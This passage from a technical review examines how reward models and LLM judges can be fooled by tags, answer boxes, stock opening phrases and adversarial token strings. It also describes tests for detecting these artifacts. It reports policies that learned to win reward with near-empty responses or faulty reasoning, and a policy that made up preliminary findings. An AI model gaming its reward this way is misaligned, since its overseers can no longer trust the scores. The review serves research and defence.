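Style becomes a problem again when answers are longer. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) warns that a critic trained on raw text can pick up verbosity, word choice or formatting. In its bug-fixing experiment, a program removed the reasoning before the critic received the corrected code. Trained on the critic's reward alone, the policy learned to make small, human-like edits but did not fix more bugs. Every example shows how large an edit is, but its correctness has to be inferred. When the researchers multiplied the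 critic's reward by the result of the unit tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Multiplying the two prevents a stylish wrong answer from outscoring a correct one, so style affects only the ranking of answers that pass. It also requires a test of correctness, which the other methods try to do without.

No such test exists for open-ended writing. Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. Human experts who compared a real abstract with a generated one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time. A panel of five language models did so 35% of the time, so these models could still detect some differences. The comparison measures resemblance to real proposals, and the later abstracts resembled them partly by citing preliminary findings that the policy had made up.

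## How the reward fails when the tags are missing, reversed or produced on purpose

A reward model that relies on tags can rank responses well as long as the tags accompany good responses as they did in training. That pattern may not hold in later responses. The tags can be missing from some or all of them, or appear in bad responses instead of good ones, and a policy can learn to write the tags because they earn reward.

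### What each change breaks

The earlier example gave 2 points for correct reasoning, none for wrong reasoning and 5 for a closing tag. The scores of a correct and a wrong response then change as follows:

| Change | Scores before | Scores after | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag missing from every response | 7 and 5 | 2 and 0 | Fixed thresholds |
| Tag missing from some responses | 7 and 5 | 2 and 5, if only the correct one lacks it | Comparisons of tagged with untagged responses |
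| Tag swapped from good to bad responses | 7 and 0 | 2 and 5 | Rankings in general |
| Tag produced on purpose | 2 and 0 | 7 and 5 | The average score as a measure of progress |

If, for example, a software update strips the tags from every response before scoring, every score drops by 5. A developer who keeps all responses scoring above 6 as training data used to keep the correct ones and now keeps none. Best-of-n selection still works, unless the tag was a readout position, because correct responses still score 2 points higher than wrong ones.

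If only some responses lack the tag, any tagged response in the example outscores any untagged one, which can badly damage best-of-n selection. As before, suppose a policy solves a problem one time in ten, so that 16 attempts include a correct one 81% of the time. Suppose also that it writes the closing tag in 20% of its attempts, whether they are right or wrong. The reward model then effectively chooses among about three tagged attempts, so it returns a correct solution only 30% of the time.

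Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, derive how much such variation weakens the link between score and correctness. If a change adds variation that is unrelated to correctness and to the original score, the correlation $\rho$ between score and correctness becomes

$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_\eta^2}}$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the original scores and $\sigma_\eta$ that of the added variation. If half of the responses are correct and a random half have the tag, these are 1 and 2.5, so a perfect correlation falls to 0.37. If the tag is missing from every response, the added variation is zero and the correlation stays perfect, even though the average score has dropped by 5.

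For this reason, Shihab and colleagues report changes in score separately from changes in correlation. They tested five process reward models on 4,687 mathematical solutions. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by 0.152, from an original 0.381, when they reordered steps that did not depend on each other. Redundant restatements of earlier steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of the solutions.

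Swapping the tags damages rankings the most. Suppose the better response in each pair has the tag, and let $q$ be the part of the margin due to content and $b$ the tag bonus. The margin is $q+b$ before the swap and $q-b$ after it, so the ranking flips if $b$ is larger than $q$. If the two parts add up this way, the average of the two margins is $q$ and half their difference is $b$. In the example, the margins are 7 and −3, so $q$ is 2 and $b$ is 5. If a model scored only the tag, the swap would reverse every pair and reduce accuracy from 100% to zero.

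When a policy learns to write the tag, its average score rises even though its reasoning is no better. Going from tagging 20% of its responses to tagging all of them raises the average by 4 points, while going from solving half the problems to solving all of them would raise it by 1. This is a simple case of what Fanconi and colleagues call reward-task decoupling. With a plain tag, the gain ends once every response has one, and the reasoning may be unharmed. The outcome is worse if the policy can get the bonus without any reasoning.

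### A benchmark whose correct answers were always in a box

In one set of RewardBench mathematics problems, every chosen response gives its final answer in a box, and every rejected response gives it under the header "# Answer". A reward model could therefore rank all of these pairs correctly just by detecting the box. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) suspected that some models did this, so in *reWordBench* they swapped the two formats and left the answers unchanged.

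The swap is one of 28 changes that they applied to RewardBench pairs, all of which should leave the better response better. Some use fixed templates, for instance wrapping the prompt and response in quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues chose ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench rankings of December 2024. Seven give a numerical score, and three are language models that pick the better of two responses (marked with an asterisk below). On the mathematics problems, they preferred the chosen response this often:

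| Reward model | Original formats | Swapped formats |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 95% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B* | 95% | 80% |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B* | 97% | 83% |
| GRM, Llama 3B | 93% | 80% |
| URM, Llama 8B | 98% | 91% |
| GRM, Llama 8B | 91% | 86% |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B* | 84% | 79% |
| QRM, Llama 8B | 55% | 53% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 94% | 95% |

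The first model fell from just above 95% to 73%, and the average loss was about 10 points. A model that only detected the box would have scored 0% after the swap. None came close to 0%, so in most pairs something other than the answer format decided the ranking. The InternLM2 model lost nothing, so high accuracy on the original problems did not require relying on the box. The 27- and 70-billion-parameter Skywork models did lose accuracy, so large size did not prevent the problem.

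Wu and colleagues found that the swap sharply lowered the scores of the chosen responses and raised those of the rejected ones. We would expect this if the box raises the score or the header lowers it. If the swap had only made the responses look unfamiliar, both sets of scores should have fallen.

The 73% may still overstate how well the model judges mathematics. In Wu and colleagues' printed example, the chosen solution has equations in formal notation, while the rejected one is written in plain sentences. The swap doesn't remove that difference, so a model could still use it to pick the right response.

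In a test with computer code, added comments generally affected reward models' accuracy more when they differed between the two responses than when they were the same. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs, accuracy changed by 7 points or less for eight of the ten models. When they added "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the faulty one, accuracy fell below 50% for eight of the ten, and one model fell from 96% to 10%. These comments are more misleading than a tag because they express an opinion about the code, but they don't change what either program does.

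The numerical model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picked a reward model by its RewardBench rank could have picked the wrong one.

Some newer reward models are much less affected by style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results from RM-Bench, a test suite whose hard pairs set style against quality. On those pairs, the two Skywork-Reward models in the table above scored 49.3% and 42.1%, both below chance. A successor built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.5%, and a version trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 93.5%. That last model scored 97.6% on the easy pairs, so its score fell only 4 points when style conflicted with quality, compared with 47 points for the older Gemma model.

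The progress is uneven. A successor of the same size (8 billion parameters) built on Qwen3 scored 70.1% on the hard pairs, and one with 0.6 billion parameters scored 54.8%. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the larger model was the most accurate at 70%, but its ranking consistency across paraphrases was only 58%. Neither benchmark repeats the box swap, so it is unclear whether the improvement on general style extends to answer formats.

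### Solutions without their questions

A reward model can ignore formatting and still use a shortcut. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), Xu, Dong and colleagues deleted or altered parts of the input to reward models that judge mathematical solutions, and measured how much the scores changed. In the main experiment, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 32 solutions to each question.

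Removing the question changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them more still, particularly on GSM8K. Cutting half of the solution's steps also clearly changed the scores, especially when the second half was missing. Deleting every step and leaving only the boxed final answer changed the scores most.

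In that last result, the score changed even though the box was still there, which is evidence against the view that these models respond only to tags. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models reward coherent solutions, whether or not they answer the question. A policy could exploit this by writing a coherent solution to an easier problem, and tests that change only the tags would not detect it.

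The evidence for this shortcut is weaker than the title suggests. Mathematical solutions often restate the figures from the question, so even a careful human grader could judge many of them without seeing it. Changing the numbers in a question makes the old solution wrong, so its score should fall. The experiments with altered numbers therefore show that the model uses the question when it has one.

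The effect on best-of-n selection supports this more moderate reading. A small Llama model, which solved 24.8% of the problems on average at the first attempt, wrote eight solutions to each, and a reward model trained on final answers picked one:

| What the reward model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and complete solution | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% |
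| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues call the loss from removing the question minor, but it was 3.0 of the 10.4 points that selection had gained, about as much as the loss from removing half of the solution. With a stronger policy and 16 attempts, the loss was only 0.4 points, but selection had gained only 2.1 points there. The 24.0% in the last row is reasonable because every solution is wrong when paired with the wrong question, so even an ideal judge could do no better than choose at random.

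Reward models differ in how much a mismatched question lowers their scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) repeated that test with two process reward models whose scores run from 0 to 1. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 when the question did not belong to the solution. Qwen's hardly changed, which is the failure that Xu and colleagues describe. Rewording a solution or making it wordier moved both models' scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so by this test neither relied much on style.

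### When a policy finds the artifact

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only these reward models' scores. The reward rose above 0.9 while the policy solved fewer than 4% of the problems. About 43% of the gain in reward came from style. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such graders, says this share vanishes when the responses are rephrased. The same reward models had passed the test with reworded solutions, but that test used ordinary solutions, and the policy was now producing responses that no ordinary solver would write.

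The policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning with Skywork's reward model, and as little as possible with Qwen's. With Qwen's model, a response's score was that of its worst step, and a step with almost no content contains little that can be marked wrong.

Even a stock phrase with no solution can fool a language model that acts as a judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, was given the question and had to decide whether the policy's response matched a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems, and the judge was accepting stock phrases of the kind that open a solution.

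Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty responses, either openings like these or stray symbols, on five sets of questions. All ten should always fail. The judges accepted them this often:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
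| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judges combined good agreement with GPT-4o and few false acceptances, while the larger Qwen2.5 judges were easier to fool. Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false acceptance rate to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped more. The 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

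Zhao and colleagues' main repair was new training data. They started from 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that fragment incorrect. The fragments resemble the start of a good response but contain no answer, so a judge trained on them has to learn not to accept a response for its opening alone. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses.

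A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data accepted the near-empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. A judge trained from the same starting model on the original data alone accepted them 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% at worst. The original data therefore account for much of the low acceptance rate, and adding the fragments mainly improved the worst case.

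A judge can also avoid false acceptances by rejecting too much. *Checking the Checkers* cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The repaired judge does not seem to have this fault, because its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge without the fragments. The repair covers nearly empty responses, and a judge could handle those correctly but still overrate a long, wrong solution in the right tags.

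### From a weakness to a collapse

A weakness in a judge leads to a collapse only if the policy stumbles on it during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which weakness a policy will exploit first from what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of them that show a given pattern, and FPR is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 75% of the time has an exposure of 1.92, or about two undeserved rewards per step.

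To test the formula, a small policy was first fine-tuned to produce 14 near-empty patterns at set rates, then trained against seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in these runs. A list of a judge's weaknesses is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will do.

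The experiment also explains why such collapses are not more common. Before the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses showed any of the patterns, and policies that skipped the fine-tuning exploited nothing in 300 training steps. Two of the seven judges, including the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 from 2026, accepted almost none of the patterns. But the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed happened without such fine-tuning, so the patterns must sometimes occur naturally often enough to start one.

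Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, ones that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The reason lies in GRPO, the training algorithm, which compares several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with rewards of 1 or 0, of which a share $q$ earn 1, each rewarded response gets an advantage of

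$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If only one of the eight responses earns a reward, its advantage is 2.5. If six do, each has an advantage of 0.54. On a hard problem, an accepted empty response is often the only one rewarded, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. The low accuracy of the AIME policy fits this account, because a policy that almost never solves a problem has few rewards for correct answers to learn from.

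Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, a tag bonus drives learning only while some responses in the group lack the tag.

### Rewarding format and nothing else

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward based only on format. A response earned 1 point if it was in the right format and 0 otherwise, whether or not its answer was correct. The models' accuracy still rose, which appears to support such rewards.

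Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters averaged 36.6% on three mathematics tests before training, 51.6% after training that rewarded only format, and 53.0% after training that rewarded correct answers. The two rewards produced nearly the same accuracy for the first 15 or so training steps, and Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the overall improvement to this phase. The format-only model then levelled off and had barely improved further after 100 steps. This plateau follows from the GRPO formula, since a group in which every response has the right format gives the model nothing more to learn. Adding a reward for moderate length, still without checking answers, raised the average to 56.8%.

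The benefit depended on the model:

| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% |

Rewarding format alone produced 91% of the gain from rewarding correct answers with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 59% with Llama and 44% with Mistral. Xin and colleagues argue that the training brings out abilities a model already has, and they expect it to do little for a weak starting model. Training hardly changed the share of problems that the Qwen model solved at least once in 64 attempts, which supports their argument. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, that share was 94.0% before and after.

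Much of the gain may come from making answers readable to a program. In a separate comparison on MATH500, format-only training raised the share of responses in the right format from 87.3% to 96.3%, and the share of correct answers from 61.7% to 70.1%. If the grader counts badly formatted responses as wrong, accuracy among the well-formatted ones rose only from 71% to 73%. Most of the improvement would then be in formatting, which is useful to anyone who relies on the program but is weak evidence of better reasoning.

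This problem also affects rewards for correct answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version that its developers had trained on problems with checkable answers. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than the base models under published grading programs. When the same outputs were graded by a program that also accepted answers stated in plain text, the gain was only 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from where the models put their answers. The effect was almost absent in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method. It was also almost absent on free-form mathematics tests, where base and trained models alike had already put 96% to 97% of their readable answers in a box.

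## Detecting the shortcut by changing the input

Before training a policy, developers can look for these failures by editing stored responses and scoring them again. This requires only the reward model's scores, not access to its weights.

### Four versions of each response

The basic test varies two things: whether the tags are present and whether the reasoning is correct.

1. Collect a few hundred correct, tagged responses, preferably from the policy that the reward model will score.
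2. Make a corrupted copy of each, for example by changing a number in one step and carrying the error through to the answer.
3. Delete the tags from a copy of both versions with a short program that changes nothing else.
4. Score all four versions under the same prompt, one that does not ask for tags.

Suppose the average scores are:

| | Correct | Corrupted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
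| Untagged | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 4.5 | 4.1 | |

The tag effect averages 4.3 points (from 4.5 and 4.1), and the content effect averages 0.6 (from 0.8 and 0.4). The tags therefore change the score about seven times as much as the error does. A wrong tagged response scores 3.7 points higher than a correct untagged one, so the reward model assigns a probability of about 0.98 that the wrong response is better.

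The 4.1 is the most informative number in the table. The tags raise the score of a corrupted response almost as much as that of a correct one, whereas they would not raise it at all if they were only a readout position. However, the error lowers the score twice as much when the tags are present (0.8 against 0.4), so the tags may also serve as a readout position to a small extent.

An average can hide a mix of large and small effects, so it helps to count how many corrupted tagged responses score higher than their correct untagged versions. A few hundred responses are usually enough. If the tag effect varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 200 responses has a standard error of about 0.11.

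The content effect depends on how severe the corruption is, so one kind is not enough. Changing a step but leaving the final answer correct tests whether the reward model judges the reasoning, while changing only the final answer tests whether it checks the answer.

Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o make and check their edits, then inspected by hand every pair whose score moved by more than 0.5. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the average score by 0.78 with Qwen's process reward model but only 0.15 with Skywork's. Skywork's small penalty may be partly reasonable, because the solution in the printed example merely assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before.

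A program can delete tags exactly, but changing a numbered list into prose takes a language model, which may change other things too. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting each text twice. In the film review mentioned earlier, GPT-4o removed the typos along with the opening vowel, and the score rose by 2 points. When it then restored the vowel, the score did not change. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

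The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature under test. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

### Empty, renamed and swapped tags

A tagged response with nothing between the tags has no reasoning to reward, so a high score is strong evidence of a bonus for the tags. A low score is weaker evidence against one, because the model may give the bonus only when the tags contain something that looks like reasoning, so it helps to test fluent filler too. Zhao and colleagues found that empty phrases like those that open a solution usually fooled judges more than stray symbols did.

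Renaming the tags, for example from "think" to "work", shows whether the reward model depends on the exact string or only on the boundary it marks. If renaming the tags lowers the score as much as deleting them, the model depends on the exact string. If deleting them lowers the score a lot but renaming them doesn't change it, the model depends on having some marked boundary, which is easier to defend.

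A format swap removes the tags from the correct response and adds them to the wrong one, much as Wu and colleagues exchanged boxes and headers. With the scores above, the margin goes from 6.0 − 1.1 = 4.9 to 1.5 − 5.2 = −3.7. The average of the two margins is again the content effect, 0.6, and half their difference is the tag effect, 4.3. The swap doesn't show whether the tag adds more to correct responses than to wrong ones, but it works on any benchmark with two formats.

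*RM-Bench* (2024) applies the same idea to three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In "easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in "normal" ones both responses have the same style, and in "hard" ones the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The reward model in the example would score 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 0% on hard ones. Its average over the example's four possible comparisons would be 75%, which hides the failure on hard ones, so the three accuracies should be reported separately.

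Another check needs no edits. Write $r_{RF}$ for the correlation between reward and format, $r_{RC}$ for that between reward and correctness, and $r_{FC}$ for that between format and correctness. The correlation between reward and format after controlling for correctness is

$$r_{RF \cdot C} = \frac{r_{RF} - r_{RC}\,r_{FC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RC}^2)(1-r_{FC}^2)}}.$$

The control matters because tags and good responses are often correlated. Suppose half of the responses have tags, and 80% of the tagged ones and 40% of the untagged ones are correct. If a reward model scored only tags, its scores would have a correlation of 0.41 with correctness. Their correlation with format would be 1, both before and after the control.

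This calculation helped interpret the R-AIRL correlations, but it cannot replace the edits, because tagged responses may also be clearer or more complete, which a measure of correctness does not capture.

### When the benchmark has the same artifact

If every chosen response in a benchmark has tags and no rejected one does, a model that scores only tags and a model that scores only reasoning will both reach 100% accuracy. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model is scoring tags or reasoning, however many pairs the benchmark contains.

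*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives the boxes in RewardBench's mathematics problems as one reason the benchmark may not be a fair test of reward models. It also notes that GPT-4 supplied the correct labels for some of the chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Length and detail are further cues in the mathematics problems. According to *AceMath* (2024), people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, and the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. Accuracy on these problems exceeds 95%. On RewardMATH, where GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions and language models wrote the incorrect ones, most reward models score around 30% or lower.

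Much of that drop comes from the harder task, since RewardMATH sets nine wrong solutions against each correct one. If the nine comparisons were independent, a model that won each one 95% of the time would win all nine 63% of the time. On the same assumption, a model that scored 30% would win about 87% of single comparisons. The difference in style may explain the remaining gap, but the wrong solutions also differ.

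Benchmark designers can check for such cues by training a simple classifier on stylistic features alone. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), one classifier used the frequencies of 150 common function words and another used measures such as length and punctuation. They identified the preferred responses with 61% to 65% accuracy. The paper concludes that style alone cannot reliably separate the responses, but six reward models averaged only 60% to 68% on the same benchmark. Paraphrasing every response changed the reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is better evidence that they weren't relying on style.

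### Is the untagged response merely strange?

The main objection to these tests is that an untagged response may score low only because it is unfamiliar, even if the reward model has learned nothing specific about tags. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines this problem for methods that explain a model by deleting words and seeing how its output changes.

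An answer can lose points just for being unusual. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Most of the judges it tested favoured the less surprising answer more strongly than people did.

Ordinary reward models can have a similar bias. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored one-word answers with ten reward models. After controlling for how positive or negative each word was, they found that more frequent words scored higher in five models when the question was about the "greatest" thing ever, in eight when it was about the "worst", and in two when it was about the "best". The effect therefore depends a good deal on the prompt.

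If untagged responses occur in use, scoring a correct one below a wrong tagged one is a ranking error whatever the cause. The cause matters for predicting other errors, since a reward model that penalises odd text in general would also penalise unusual phrasing.

Two controls help to separate the explanations. One is to make an equally unfamiliar edit elsewhere and leave the tags alone. The other is to replace the tags with something that does the same job. Suppose a correct response then scores as follows:

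| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Tags deleted | 1.5 |
| Tags renamed | 2.1 |
| Tags kept, odd strings added elsewhere | 5.4 |

The odd strings lower the score by 0.6 points, and renaming the tags lowers it by 3.9. If strangeness has the same effect in both cases, the remaining 3.3 points of the drop depend on the exact tags. Deleting the tags lowers the score by 0.6 more than renaming them, perhaps because the boundary is gone. If the odd strings had lowered the score by 4 points, the test would have given little reason to suspect the tags.

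To make the edits equally unfamiliar, one can choose strings that raise the response's perplexity about as much as renaming the tags does. In a related test, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measures perplexity to find out whether judges' bias between languages is only a bias against high-perplexity text.

Replacing text is generally safer than erasing or masking it. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) altered important words in several ways and ran a detector for unusual input. With an instruction-tuned model, the detector often flagged texts with erased or masked words, but not texts in which another language model had written replacements. Plain headings or renamed tags are therefore better comparisons than deletion, and using several replacements reduces the risk that a single strange one distorts the result.

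The 2021 paper on unfamiliar input recommends training the model on texts with missing words, so that such texts become familiar. This works, but if the reward model is already in use, we would then be testing the retrained model instead of the original.

Adding tags to untagged wrong responses provides further evidence if untagged responses were common in training, because any increase in score can't then be explained by the untagged versions being unusual. If every training response had tags, the comparison doesn't help, because adding tags also makes the response more like the training data.

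### Searching for unknown artifacts

All of these tests require someone to suspect the tags first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for possible shortcuts. A language model reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than three bullet points", each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A program runs every pattern over the dataset, keeps those that predict a label and tests them again on held-out examples. Another language model then removes the pattern from some examples, and the pattern counts as a shortcut only if the trained model's prediction changes.

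The last stage, editing the inputs, matters because a pattern can predict the label without affecting the model's predictions. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the search reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten. The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, used nine of them and that its relative RoBERTa used six. They did not confirm that either model used the pattern most strongly linked to a label, but there were only 27 usable edits, so the test could have missed a modest effect. In film reviews, words like "terrible" and "excellent" predicted the label well, but removing the words while keeping the sentiment did not shift the predictions for any of the 13 patterns tested.

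Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2. These are some of the patterns it found:

| Subset | Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
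| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% |

The odds ratio divides the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) explains that most prompts in RewardBench 2 have one chosen and three rejected responses. A random response is therefore rejected 75% of the time, so the 82% in the last column is only slightly above chance. The odds ratio for length is large because only about 42% of the shorter responses are rejected. The 47% for section headers is nearly twice the 25% expected by chance.

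The stock phrase in mathematics is the clearest candidate for an artifact, because it may only identify a language model that wrote many of the correct solutions. Apologies in the safety subset are different, since refusing a harmful request is often right and refusals normally include an apology.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they ran this search without a reward model. The patterns are correlations in the benchmark, and a given reward model may use all of them or none. To find out whether a model uses the stock phrase, someone would have to delete the phrase from the responses and score them again with that model.

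*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a reward model's scores instead. It generated possible explanations for 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter model, filtered them using edited responses, and identified six features that a policy might exploit.

Christian and colleagues searched without a dataset by having each of their ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for the models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The lowest-scoring tokens for one 3-billion-parameter model were mostly code fragments and markup, including long rows of number signs. For a 2-billion-parameter model from the same developer, the lowest-scoring tokens were instead slurs and words for violence.

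A row of number signs is a bad answer to the question, so its low score is little evidence of how the model scores headers in a long response. Comparing scores on opposite questions is more informative. Christian and colleagues found a few tokens that scored well as answers to both what is the "best" thing ever and what is the "worst". Some of these, such as "depends", are reasonable answers to both questions, but formatting that scored well on both would be suspicious.

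The models' rankings also depended on which language model each was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) follows up on this finding using the same kind of search. If reward models can inherit formatting preferences this way too, examining only the preference data would miss some of them.

An exhaustive search is impossible for longer strings, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about two quadrillion three-token sequences. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed mathematical solutions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the string they found raised the average score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. Such strings consisted mostly of connecting words like "therefore" and formatting tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the best string raised the average only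 from 0.32 to 0.39.

### Reporting a negative result

A test that finds no dependence on formatting is also worth publishing, and Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, provide a good example. Their detector is not a reward model. It is a small model that reads the record of an AI agent's work on a command-line task and estimates whether the agent cheated. Markers in the record label each entry by type, such as a command or an observation, and separate it from the next. The detector might have learned to use these markers instead of the agent's behaviour, so Belenky and colleagues changed them in five ways in all 690 test records:

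| Change | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9467 |
| Type labels removed | 0.9433 |
| Separators removed | 0.9468 |
| All markers removed | 0.9433 |
| Every entry labelled an observation | 0.9414 |
| Type labels shuffled | 0.9455 |

AUC is the same measure as AUROC, applied here to records with and without cheating. No variant lowered it by more than 0.005. The table gives the results for the unaltered input and every variant, including two with misleading labels instead of missing ones.

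The paper also shows that the detector's AUC can fall when an edit removes something important. Removing the agent's written reasoning lowered it to 0.62. In a smaller set of 442 records, deleting the single most influential action lowered it from 0.965 to 0.916, while deleting a random action lowered it only to 0.962. The small effect of the markers is more informative because other edits did lower the AUC.

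The result would be stronger if it included a margin of error and the average change in scores. By a standard formula, an AUC from this many records has a standard error of about 0.01, although a difference in AUC measured on the same records is usually more precise. The average change matters because AUC depends only on the order of the records. If the markers added the same amount to every score, removing them all would leave the AUC unchanged. Altering the markers only in the records with cheating, or only in those without, would reveal such an increase.

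Passing this test also doesn't make the detector robust in general. Belenky and colleagues built a short token sequence that the detector gave a 0.3% probability of cheating, and changing one token raised that to 87.7%.

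## Looking inside the reward model for the source of the score

Editing stored responses shows how much the tags change a score, but not which parts of the model produce the change. Researchers who have the model's weights can also measure and alter its internal computations. Some methods show only that the model represents the tags, while others show that this representation affects the score.

### Replacing one token at a time

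A model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, measure a token's influence by replacing its embedding with that of a neutral "null" token and recording the change in reward:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

Here $E$ is the list of embeddings, and $E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}$ is the same list with the null token at position $i$. If this replacement lowers the reward from 7 to 2, the influence of token $i$ is 5.

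A 500-token response would need 501 runs of the reward model, so they estimate all the influences at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the reward changes as each embedding changes:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E) \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The estimate assumes that the reward keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the null token. If a tag's bonus instead follows the S-shaped curve $5\,\sigma(10s-5)$, where $s$ runs from 0 at the null token to 1 at the tag, replacing the tag lowers the reward by 4.93. The gradient estimate is only 0.33, because the curve is nearly flat at $s=1$. Tags contain few tokens, so replacing them exactly takes little compute.

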